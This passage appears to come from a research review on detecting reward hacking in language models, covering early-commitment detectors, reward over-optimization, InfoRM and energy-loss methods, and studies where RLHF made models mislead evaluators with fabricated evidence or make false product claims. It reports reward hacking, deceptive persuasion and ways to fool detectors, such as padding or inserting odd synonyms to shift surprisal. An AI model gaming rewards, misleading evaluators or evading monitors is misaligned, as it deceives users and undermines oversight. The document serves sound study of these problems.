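TRACE requires the reward function from training, which an outside auditor may not have. Two 2026 methods replace that function with a measure of whether the model has settled on an answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, call early settling "premature answer commitment". Like TRACE, they force an answer after each reasoning step, but they use only the model's probabilities for the first token of that answer. They measure confidence as the negative entropy of those probabilities, which reaches its maximum of zero when the model is certain of the token. The detector's score is the area under the curve of confidence over the course of the reasoning.

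The experiments tested three kinds of shortcut in math problems and in questions about what short programs do. An explicit hint attributed the correct answer to a Stanford professor. An implicit hint placed the answer in the prompt without comment during training and testing. A biased grader accepted any multiple of 5 in math, or any answer containing "2" in code. An answer counted as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or bias and failed without it.

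The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Task and shortcut | AUROC, TRACE | AUROC, entropy | F1, monitor | F1, TRACE | F1, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, explicit hint | 0.702 | 0.784 | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Math, implicit hint | 0.923 | 0.874 | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
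| Math, biased grader | 0.941 | 0.928 | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.601 | 0.637 | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.708 | 0.774 | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, biased grader | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

The entropy method did about as well as TRACE in math and somewhat better in code, and it doesn't require access to the reward. It was also 11 to 18 times faster for this model, because it uses one set of probabilities per step instead of sampling eight answers. Both methods were weak on explicit hints in code.

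For math, Zhang and colleagues list three AUROC values for TRACE that match those for self-consistency to three decimal places. Self-consistency measures how often the most common forced answer recurs, whether or not that answer earns the reward, so the match suggests that one set is a copying error or that the two methods were not really separate.

Their results also show why the choice of reference answer matters. Measuring the probability of the correct answer at each step worked very well for implicit hints in math (AUROC 0.947) but failed for the biased grader (0.100). The biased grader's shortcut led to wrong answers, so the method ranked honest reasoning as more suspicious than shortcut reasoning in about nine out of ten comparisons.

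Asking the models how confident they were mostly failed too. Zhang and colleagues think the models deliberately underreported their confidence. But one of the prompts asked whether the partial reasoning was sound, and a model that gave bad reasoning a low score would have been answering correctly.

In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and sampled five forced answers each time. They compared these with the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. Self-commitment latency is the fraction of the reasoning needed before at least four of the five match the final answer.

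A small Qwen2.5 model attempted 50 school mathematics problems, once normally and once with the correct answer as a hint. The median latency was 73 percent of the reasoning without the hint and 3 percent with it, and latency had an AUROC of 0.878. Two summaries of the whole curve did better: the average share of forced answers that differed from the final one had an AUROC of 0.904, and the range between the highest and lowest match rates had an AUROC of 0.926. The original hypothesis, that honest reasoning would visibly move away from its final answer and back again, failed with an AUROC of 0.520.

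Wrong answers don't explain the separation, because it was stronger on the 40 problems that the model solved in both conditions, where latency had an AUROC of 0.931. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, however, none of those 40 would count as a shortcut, because the model could solve them without the hint. The published counts imply that only six of the 50 problems would count, since the model solved 46 with the hint and 40 without it. The experiment is clearer evidence that a hint in the prompt can be detected than that hacking can, and Shen and colleagues did not train any model to hack.

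The three measures can give different results for the same answer. Suppose a grader accepts any negative number, and a model's forced answers at the five TRACE cutoffs are −3, −40, −12, −7 and −7. All five earn the reward, so the TRACE area is 1. Only the last two match the final answer, so self-commitment comes at 75 percent, much as in honest reasoning. If the minus sign is a separate token, the entropy of the first token is close to zero at every cutoff, even before the model has settled on a number. TRACE detects that the reward is available early, but the model may not have chosen its answer by then.

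### Reward models and shortcut answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether two leading reward models could recognize shortcut reasoning. They used the models to score equal numbers of honest correct, honest incorrect, shortcut correct and shortcut incorrect answers, and accepted those above a threshold. Among the accepted answers, the share that was correct exceeded the share that was honest by 9.4 percentage points in math and 7.15 in code. They conclude that reward models favor plausible shortcut reasoning.

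The gap doesn't establish this, because a preference for correct answers is enough to produce it. A reward model that accepted every correct answer and nothing else would have a gap of 50 points, since all its accepted answers would be correct and half would be honest. Comparing the scores of honest and shortcut answers that are both correct would be more informative. Adding a sentence that warned of a mismatch between the reasoning and the model's actual decision made the reward models accept a larger share of honest answers, but in that case the detector had already identified the mismatch.

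### Honest reasons for an early answer

An early answer is evidence of hacking only if honest reasoning would have produced it later. For many questions, honest reasoning also reaches the answer early. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3 models answer after every sentence of their reasoning, with no planted shortcut. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 percent of queries, averaged over their datasets. It almost never changed when the task was to choose a software tool.

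Difficulty accounts for much of this. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On exam questions that mainly require recall, forced answers agreed well with the eventual answer from the beginning of the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, agreement started near chance and rose gradually. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an even later pattern, with the correct answer available after the first reasoning step in under 5 percent of the trials that ended correctly. The baseline for honest reasoning therefore varies widely with the task, and a threshold from one set of problems may not suit another.

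A model may also reach the reward early because it has memorized the answer. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem in a well-known mathematics benchmark, the model reproduced the rest of more than half of them exactly. A model that has seen a problem before may also have memorized its answer. Most of the TRACE experiments used the same model family, but the change in score during training suggests that memorization was not the main cause in those experiments.

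A capable model may also solve a problem without writing out any reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and the length of question that frontier models can answer at this rate has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Some of the questions test factual recall, so memory may contribute to these results. If the trend continues, stronger models will answer more problems early, and their TRACE scores will rise even without a loophole.

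A model can earn a reward on a multiple-choice question by guessing before it does any reasoning. A random choice among five options has an expected reward of 0.2, and a model that has learned which option is most often correct does better. Wang and colleagues noticed that models relied less on their reasoning after training on such questions.

Padding can also raise the score. Suppose an honest model can give the right answer only after 200 tokens of reasoning. If it stops at token 250, the area is about 0.2. If it keeps checking its work until token 800, the area is 0.75, even though it took just as long to find the answer. This concern is realistic because Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its forced answer last changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest measuring how much scores rise on clean questions after training,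 but they did not test this correction.

A model that gives the correct answer early may still not have settled on it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026), internal signals just before a model named a wrong candidate predicted that name 97 percent of the time, but predicted the final answer at close to chance. The pattern reversed with a different model, task and method of reading the signals. Forced answers might also reflect whichever candidate the model was about to discuss, though that experiment did not test them.

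The best way to tell these cases apart is still to remove the suspected shortcut and see whether the model fails, as Wang and colleagues did for their labels. This test requires knowing what the shortcut is. Without that knowledge, a high TRACE score is a reason to inspect an answer but doesn't prove that the model cheated.

### Answer availability and surprisal

These experiments provide little direct evidence about preference optimization. In the TRACE study, the hacking and honest models started from the same instruction-tuned models and went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loophole. The study does not compare an SFT model with a preference-trained one. Apart from the planted flaws, the rewards came from answer checkers and test cases, whereas a chatbot's reward usually comes from a reward model.

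A similar pattern might appear in ordinary prose. If a reward model gives the first paragraph of a reply nearly the same score as the whole reply, the rest may be padding. But a chain of thought leads to a separate final answer, which researchers can still check after removing part of the reasoning. A letter or an explanation is itself the result, so removing half of it changes what the reader gets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extended their method to open-ended tasks.

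Early availability also doesn't imply a front-loaded information profile. A model multiplying two large numbers step by step may write almost entirely predictable steps, yet be unable to give the product until the end. A model that has copied a leaked answer can invent many different justifications for it, and its later tokens may have high surprisal. Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of a forced answer, not of the reasoning the model wrote, so their measurement wouldn't distinguish these two profiles either.

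## Detecting over-optimized answers

TRACE, the method that cuts reasoning short, only works when a program can score the final answer. Most chatbot replies have no such answer, and their reward comes from a reward model. In these cases, reward hacking is usually over-optimization, where the learned reward keeps rising during training while quality as rated by an independent judge levels off or falls.

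### Why quality can fall while the reward rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for large numbers of human judgments. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. Smaller "proxy" reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimized a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. When they sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

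R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets.

If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. A common explanation for the fall, given in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), is that strong optimization produces kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its mistakes are larger. If so, unusual answers are a sensible place to look for hacking.

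More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only 40 percent over that range. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, so the result concerns the reward models more than any training method.

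Over-optimization also occurs in methods that do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits win rates after training with DPO and related methods. Correcting for length did not remove the effect.

### InfoRM's outlier detector

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a detector into a reward model called InfoRM. It compresses each prompt and answer into a list of 128 or 256 numbers, then calculates the reward from that list. In outline, training maximizes

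I(representation; preference) − λ · I(text; representation | preference)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favors keeping whatever predicts which answer people prefer. The second charges for keeping anything else about the text, at a price set by λ.

To use InfoRM as a detector, the researchers first collect answers from the SFT model and compute their average representation μ and their covariance Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. They then measure how far each answer s from the preference-trained model lies from that average, using the Mahalanobis distance:

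D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This expresses distance in units of the normal variation among SFT answers. Suppose the representation had only two numbers, uncorrelated with each other, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An answer that differs from the average by 10 units on only the first number has a distance of 1, which is unremarkable. An answer that differs by 10 units on only the second has a distance of 10, which is extreme, although both answers are the same Euclidean distance from the average.

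If the SFT representations follow a normal distribution, each distance gives the probability that an SFT answer would lie at least that far out. The detector flags an answer when this probability is below 1 percent. Miao and colleagues measure how severe the hacking is by the share of flagged answers, which they call the Mahalanobis outlier probability. When each representation has 128 numbers, a typical SFT answer has a distance of about 11.3 and the cutoff is about 13.0.

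The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and prompts from 15 datasets, including general instructions, safety tests and factual questions. GPT-4 labeled an answer as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of caution or strayed far from the question. Hacked answers had much larger distances than other answers from the same preference-trained models. With an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early in PPO training and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the trained model over the SFT model also declined late in training. For Llama 2, using the outlier share to decide when to stop training gave better win rates than completing the run, with or without a KL penalty.

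Each model started from its own SFT version, so these results isolate the preference stage. They are less informative about the detector's accuracy, because Miao and colleagues present graphs of distances and outlier shares but don't report how often the detector misses hacks or raises false alarms. GPT-4's three criteria also describe conspicuous failures. A fluent, relevant answer with invented facts could earn an undeserved reward without meeting any of them.

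### Dependence on the SFT answers

The distance measures how much a new answer differs from the SFT answers, not its quality. If the SFT model already refuses too often, another needless refusal will look normal. If its answers are all short paragraphs, a useful table might look suspicious, unless InfoRM has learned to ignore format.

The researchers also discard the most extreme SFT answers from the reference set so that the rest fit a normal distribution better. This makes ordinary answers look less varied than they are, so more than 1 percent of them could cross the cutoff. Running the detector on SFT answers held back from the reference set, and on good answers by other writers, would measure the real false-alarm rate.

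The outlier test also depends on InfoRM's representation. In an ordinary reward model's representation, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers, so a developer can't simply add the test to an existing reward model. Even in InfoRM's representation, straight-line distance and the angle between representations did poorly at separating hacked answers from sound ones.

### Energy loss and gradient fingerprints

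Two other detectors use internal values from the model that wrote the answer. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines energy loss as the sum of the absolute values entering the model's final layer minus the sum of the absolute values leaving it, averaged over the answer's tokens. If the numbers entering for a token are 3, −4 and 2 and those leaving are 1, −2 and 1, the energy loss for that token is 9 − 4 = 5. Energy loss rose during PPO in all the models tested, and it rose most for answers that GPT-4 labeled as hacked.

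They argue that high energy loss limits how much an answer can depend on its prompt. The experimental pattern is better evidence for this than their proof, which concerns only an upper limit on that dependence. The limit can fall without the actual dependence falling, and past a certain threshold more energy loss raises the limit again.

Wang and colleagues' gradient fingerprint method, a rival to TRACE, computes how selected parts of a model would have to change to lower the total surprisal it assigns to a chain of thought it wrote. The method compresses the result for each answer and sorts the answers into two clusters. An inspector reads 16 examples from each cluster to decide which contains the hacking. F1 was about 0.8 on code and logic questions but dropped on mathematics once more than 90 percent of answers were hacked, because the clustering favors groups of similar size. The experiments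 used checkable rewards, so they do not show how well the method works after preference training.

The methods differ greatly in the access they require:

| Method | Quantity measured | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | Distance from SFT answers in a reward model's representation | The answers, a trained InfoRM model and SFT answers for reference |
| Energy loss | Change in total size across the final layer | Internal values from the writing model and its SFT version |
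| Gradient fingerprints | Direction of change that would lower an answer's surprisal | The writing model's weights, gradient calculations and a few inspected examples |
| Surprisal profile | Predictability of each token to an outside reader | The prompt, the answer and another language model |

### What surprisal profiles could add

The main advantage of a surprisal profile is that an auditor could compute one for a commercial chatbot without seeing its weights or reward model. The profile could also show where in an answer something changes, unlike a single distance for the whole answer.

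GPT-4's three kinds of hacking would probably leave different traces. Severe repetition should bring surprisal close to zero once the copying begins. A stock refusal should have low surprisal throughout and look much the same after unrelated questions. An answer that strays from the question might have a surprisal peak where the subject changes, then return to normal. A detector that checks only for low average surprisal could therefore miss the third kind.

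Good answers can have the same features as over-optimized ones. Song lyrics repeat, contracts use stock phrases, and an answer to a two-part question changes subject halfway through. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also lower surprisal, as it did for Zephyr's stories, so a detector calibrated on base-model text might mostly detect SFT.

Comparing each answer with several SFT answers to the same prompt would control for topic and largely for genre. Measuring all of them with the same reader over the same token positions would reduce the effect of length, but cutting every answer to 200 tokens would hide repetition that starts at token 300. The comparison also requires SFT answers, which an outside auditor usually can't get, so the method would lose much of its practical advantage.

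None of these studies validates a surprisal-profile detector on preference-trained answers. Miao and colleagues came closest in the energy-loss study, where they measured how much an answer's perplexity falls when the prompt is included. The fall tended to be smaller for answers with excessive energy loss, as one would expect from generic text that fits many questions. They used this result to support their theory and did not test how well the measure separates hacked answers from sound ones.

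Comparing perplexities can also make predictable answers appear less dependent on their prompts than they are. If a prompt lowers average surprisal from 3 nats to 2, perplexity falls by 12.7. If it lowers average surprisal from 2 nats to 1, perplexity falls by only 4.7, although the prompt supplies the same amount of information per token. Subtracting average surprisals instead of perplexities would avoid this.

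### How many flagged answers are really hacked?

When hacking is rare, most of the answers flagged by a fairly accurate detector can be sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are hacked, and the detector flags 80 percent of the hacked answers (its sensitivity) and passes 90 percent of the sound ones (its specificity). It then flags 40 hacked answers and 95 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
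|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged answers, about 30 percent, are hacked. If half of the 1,000 answers were hacked, the same detector would flag 400 hacked and 50 sound answers, and 89 percent of its flags would be right. F1 would rise from 0.43 to 0.84 even though the detector had not improved. An F1 score from a training run full of hacking therefore does not show how the detector would perform on a deployed chatbot that rarely hacks.

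Raising specificity helps greatly when hacking is rare. At 99 percent specificity, the detector would flag about 10 of the 950 sound answers, and about 80 percent of its flags would be correct. InfoRM's cutoff is meant to achieve that level, but it would do so only if sound answers from the preference-trained model were distributed like the SFT answers.

The detector may still be useful for following a whole training run. In the table, it flags 13.5 percent of answers when the true share of hacked answers is 5 percent. If developers know the error rates, they can correct for them:

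hacked share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the estimate is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5 percent. If the flagged share later rose to 24 percent, the estimate would be 20 percent. The correction assumes that the error rates stay constant, which is doubtful if training changes the style of sound answers or produces new kinds of hacking.

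### Training against the detector

The signature a detector relies on may stop working once training rewards a model for avoiding it, an example of Goodhart's law. The model can remove the signature by answering better, but it can also change the measurement in other ways. Mistral apparently did the latter when it was rewarded for uniform surprisal and wrote much longer answers.

Surprisal would be easy to manipulate. Suppose a padded answer has 100 tokens with 1 bit each, and a detector flags answers with low average surprisal. Replacing ten ordinary words with odd synonyms at 6 bits each raises the average to 1.5 bits without adding any facts. Surprisal peaks in the right places could also make the answer's profile resemble that of an SFT answer.

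Miao and colleagues trained against their own detector by subtracting a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. The outlier share stayed low, but this is weak evidence of less hacking because training penalized the distance directly. GPT-4's comparisons are more informative. For Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred InfoRM with the penalty on 39.2 percent of harmlessness prompts and InfoRM alone on 16.3 percent, with ties on the rest. On general instructions, the figures were almost equal, at 28.6 and 27.6 percent. The penalty therefore seems to have improved answers to some prompts, though GPT-4 also supplied the hacking labels and has its own biases.

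Choosing settings or checkpoints by their detector scores favors models that pass the detector, though less strongly than including the score in the reward. Developers who use a detector in either way need another check that was not used in training or selection, such as blind human ratings of a random sample that includes answers the detector passed.

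## Information profiles, correctness and persuasion

Human ratings are a useful check on a detector, but people sometimes approve wrong answers. An information profile would add to those ratings if it could distinguish accurate text from text that merely satisfies readers. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the final answer.

### Entropy in correct and incorrect reasoning

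In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim divided each reasoning trace (one chain of thought) into steps at blank lines and averaged the model's own next-token entropy over each step. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, this average fluctuated at first and then declined towards zero in correct traces, but stayed flat and noisy in incorrect ones, with occasional sharp spikes.

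They rescaled each trace's step values so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. The global score was the variance of the rescaled values, and a low variance counted as globally uniform.

To measure local uniformity, they counted the step-to-step changes that were more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change. A trace with few such changes counts as locally uniform.

They then sampled five traces per question and kept the one with the highest or lowest score. The models were Qwen3-8B and two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, one based on Qwen (7B) and one on Llama (8B). The table gives accuracy on two of the four math tests, averaged over three random seeds.

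| Model and test | All traces | Locally uniform | Locally uneven | Globally uniform | Globally uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, AIME | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-7B, HMMT | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Llama-8B, AIME | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Llama-8B, HMMT | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

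Gwak and colleagues conclude that information in correct traces tends to change smoothly between steps but vary widely overall. The claim about smooth changes between steps has more support. Across the 12 combinations of model and test, choosing the most locally uniform trace beat the average accuracy in ten and equaled it in two. Choosing the globally uneven trace beat choosing the globally uniform one in only seven, and did worse in five. For Llama on HMMT, the globally uniform traces were clearly more accurate, at 0.27 against 0.18.

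The tests are also small. AIME, HMMT and a third competition set have 30 questions each, so the rise from 0.40 to 0.53 is a difference of four questions. Llama's global result on AIME comes from one seed, where accuracy was 0.40 for uneven traces and 0.10 for uniform ones. The other two seeds showed no difference. On the largest math test, with 272 questions, local uniformity made a difference only for Qwen-7B (0.31 against 0.26).

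### What the uniformity scores respond to

Rescaling each trace can make a trace with one extreme spike count as much more uniform on the global score. Suppose entropy falls evenly from 1 nat to 0 over 99 steps, which gives a variance of 0.085. Adding a single step at 5 nats compresses the other values into the bottom fifth of the scale, and the variance drops to about 0.011. A preference for globally uneven traces may therefore partly be a preference for traces without such a spike, which is close to what the local score already measures.

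The local score counts jumps without dividing by the number of steps, which gives short traces an advantage. Gwak and colleagues compared their scores with measures of confidence and entropy, but not with choosing the shortest trace. The threshold for counting a jump also depends on each trace's variation, so a trace that swings between 0 and 1 at every step has no counted jumps.

In one robustness check, Gwak and colleagues used steps of 2,048 tokens, and the locally uniform and locally uneven selections had identical accuracy in all nine combinations they tested. They treat this as consistent with the main result, but more likely there were too few steps for any change to pass the threshold. With their formula, a change can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean only if there are at least 11 changes, which would take over 22,000 tokens of reasoning. The global result held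 in eight of the nine combinations with these longer steps, but in only four when steps began at words such as "But" and "Wait". With those word-based steps, the result reversed for Qwen-7B on AIME, where accuracy was 0.27 for uneven traces and 0.43 for uniform ones.

In the experiment most relevant to readers, Gwak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen-7B to solve the AIME problems as if explaining them to a listener. Global variance rose by about 6 and 11 percent, respectively, and the number of local jumps fell by about 29 and 18 percent. Both changes are associated with correct answers, yet accuracy fell by four percentage points in each model. That is about one question, so the drop may be noise, but there was no sign of the improvement we would expect if these features made reasoning better. Asking a model to communicate more clearly can apparently produce the information profile associated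 with correct answers without improving accuracy.

Other studies agree that entropy and correctness are related but disagree about how. *ERR+* (2026) reports sharper declines in average entropy for correct traces. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports almost no correlation between the size of the total drop and correctness (−0.06), but chains where entropy fell at every step were correct 72.3 percent of the time. The published odds ratio of 2.5 implies that the other chains were correct about 51 percent of the time. Short chains have fewer steps at which entropy can rise, so some of the gap could be because easier problems produce shorter chains.

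*InfoDensity* found that the change in entropy at a single step was too noisy to show whether that step was correct. In three of its five models, entropy also fell along incorrect traces, though more slowly.

### When falling entropy means progress

Entropy can fall because a model is assigning more probability to the right answer or because it is assigning more to a wrong one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the next step of reasoning raises the probability of the wrong answer to 0.9, the entropy of the answer falls from 1 bit to 0.47, while the surprisal of the correct answer rises from 1 bit to 3.3.

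Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, define the condition under which falling entropy is a good sign. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The assumption is that, at every stage of the reasoning,

E[log(p after the step / p before it) | answer entropy falls] > 0

Individual steps may still mislead, as long as the steps that make the model more certain also make the correct answer more likely on average. Next-token prediction does not guarantee this, because a model trained on confident but mistaken reasoning would learn to become confident in the same mistakes. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore expect the condition to depend on whether training links reasoning to correct answers.

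Testing the condition at every step would have taken too much computation, so they stopped each trace at regular checkpoints, sampled 16 continuations from each checkpoint and recorded the final answers. Within each trace, they correlated the entropy of those answers with the surprisal of the correct one. A positive correlation means that the correct answer usually becomes more likely as the model becomes more certain. The table gives the average correlation for five models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

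| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, instruction-tuned | MATH, base | MATH, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The correlation was higher after instruction tuning in 23 of 24 comparisons across all the models and tests. Part of this rise could reflect better accuracy. With two possible answers, raising the probability of the correct one lowers entropy only if it is already the more likely answer. The correlation therefore tends to be positive for a model that usually favors the correct answer and negative for a model that usually favors a wrong one. Comparing the models on questions they answer equally well would show whether training improved anything beyond accuracy.

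A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on the harder MATH problems, the lowest of any model on that test. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute low values on MATH to problems that exceed a model's abilities. For this model, the experiment's limit of 600 generated tokens seems at least as likely a cause, because reasoning models often write far more than that on competition problems. The experiment grouped all outputs without a readable answer into a single "null" category, so if more and more continuations reached the limit before giving an answer, the model would appear to grow certain of a wrong one.

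The study labels its instruction-tuned models as SFT models, but at least one of them, Llama 3.1, had also been through preference optimization. In a separate experiment that isolates SFT, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues fine-tuned the Gemma-2-2B base model on worked solutions to GSM8K problems and measured the correlation every 25 training steps. It started negative and became steadily positive, so imitating correct reasoning is enough to produce the correlation. They did not train any model on a preference reward. Such a reward might strengthen the correlation if raters can recognize correct reasoning. If they can't, it might strengthen whatever makes a conclusion look right, much as flawed graders led models to settle early on wrong answers.

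The answer entropy in this study is also a different quantity from the entropy per step that Gwak and colleagues measured, and neither study used an outside reader.

### Wrong answers that persuade evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on preference training and persuasion. The experiment compared SFT models with the same models after PPO, so the differences come from the reinforcement learning stage. The models were small by current standards.

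Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In APPS, the model wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators were paid more for correct judgments and were not told which model had produced an answer.

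For QuALITY, the reward came either from a reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments or from a general one trained on chatbot preferences. For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, a rule that imitated how evaluators checked code in a pilot study. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both models got wrong.

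| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, and with the general reward on QuALITY it stayed close to 50 percent, the level expected from guessing. Evaluators did not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the passages for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

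Wen and colleagues found that arguments for wrong answers became more consistent after PPO. Previously, an argument might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. Invented evidence, including made-up statistics presented as quotations, also became more believable. After PPO, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read. One passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3 percent.

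A later replication attempt gives strong reasons not to generalize from the QuALITY results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86 to 88 percent of questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not see the passages at all. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could reward only how the argument sounded.

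Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using full passages, a newer Llama model and a prompt that asked for reasoning first. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. About a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short, but this flaw was less serious.

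*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that many developers truncate text and that real evaluators rarely have time to check a long article. This fairly describes some human feedback, but the original paper did not mention either restriction. The experiment is still good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward cannot detect errors, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary preference training.

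### Satisfaction and disregard for truth

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that had the relevant facts. They used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. In a simulated shop, a customer asked for a product with a certain feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear.

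Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B claimed that a product had a given feature in 20.9 percent of cases where this was unknown and 11.8 percent of cases where it was false. After RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, it did so in 84.5 and 67.9 percent of cases, respectively. The share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent. Comparing the same model before and after RLHF isolates the effect of that stage, but rewarding a model for pleasing customers before they have used the product creates an unusually strong incentive to exaggerate.

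Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate how likely it considered each claim, and compared this belief with what it told the customer. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's belief and its yes-or-no claim. Honest answers and systematic lies both give an index near 0, because in both cases the claims depend on the beliefs. An index near 1 means that they are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

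Greater optimism could explain some of that rise. Suppose a model has ten beliefs, spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95, and says "yes" to the top five. Its index is 0.13. If it then says "yes" to all but the lowest, the index rises to 0.48, even though its beliefs still fully determine its claims. The model has only lowered the level of belief at which it says "yes". That would still mislead customers, but it is not indifference. The counts of false claims are therefore easier to interpret than the index.

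The study divided misleading language into four types and used OpenAI's o3-mini to label them. In the shop, all four became more common after RLHF:

| Type | Increase after RLHF | Effect on customers' decisions after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric (fluent language without substance) | 39.8% | None detected |
| Weasel words (vague qualifiers) | 26.8% | None detected |
| Paltering (true statements chosen to mislead) | 57.8% | Strongly harmful |
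| Unverified claims | 55.6% | Harmful |

The increases were much smaller on two other sets of prompts, about 4 to 10 percent. Human annotators agreed poorly with one another on these labels, although o3-mini matched the majority label 70 to 90 percent of the time.

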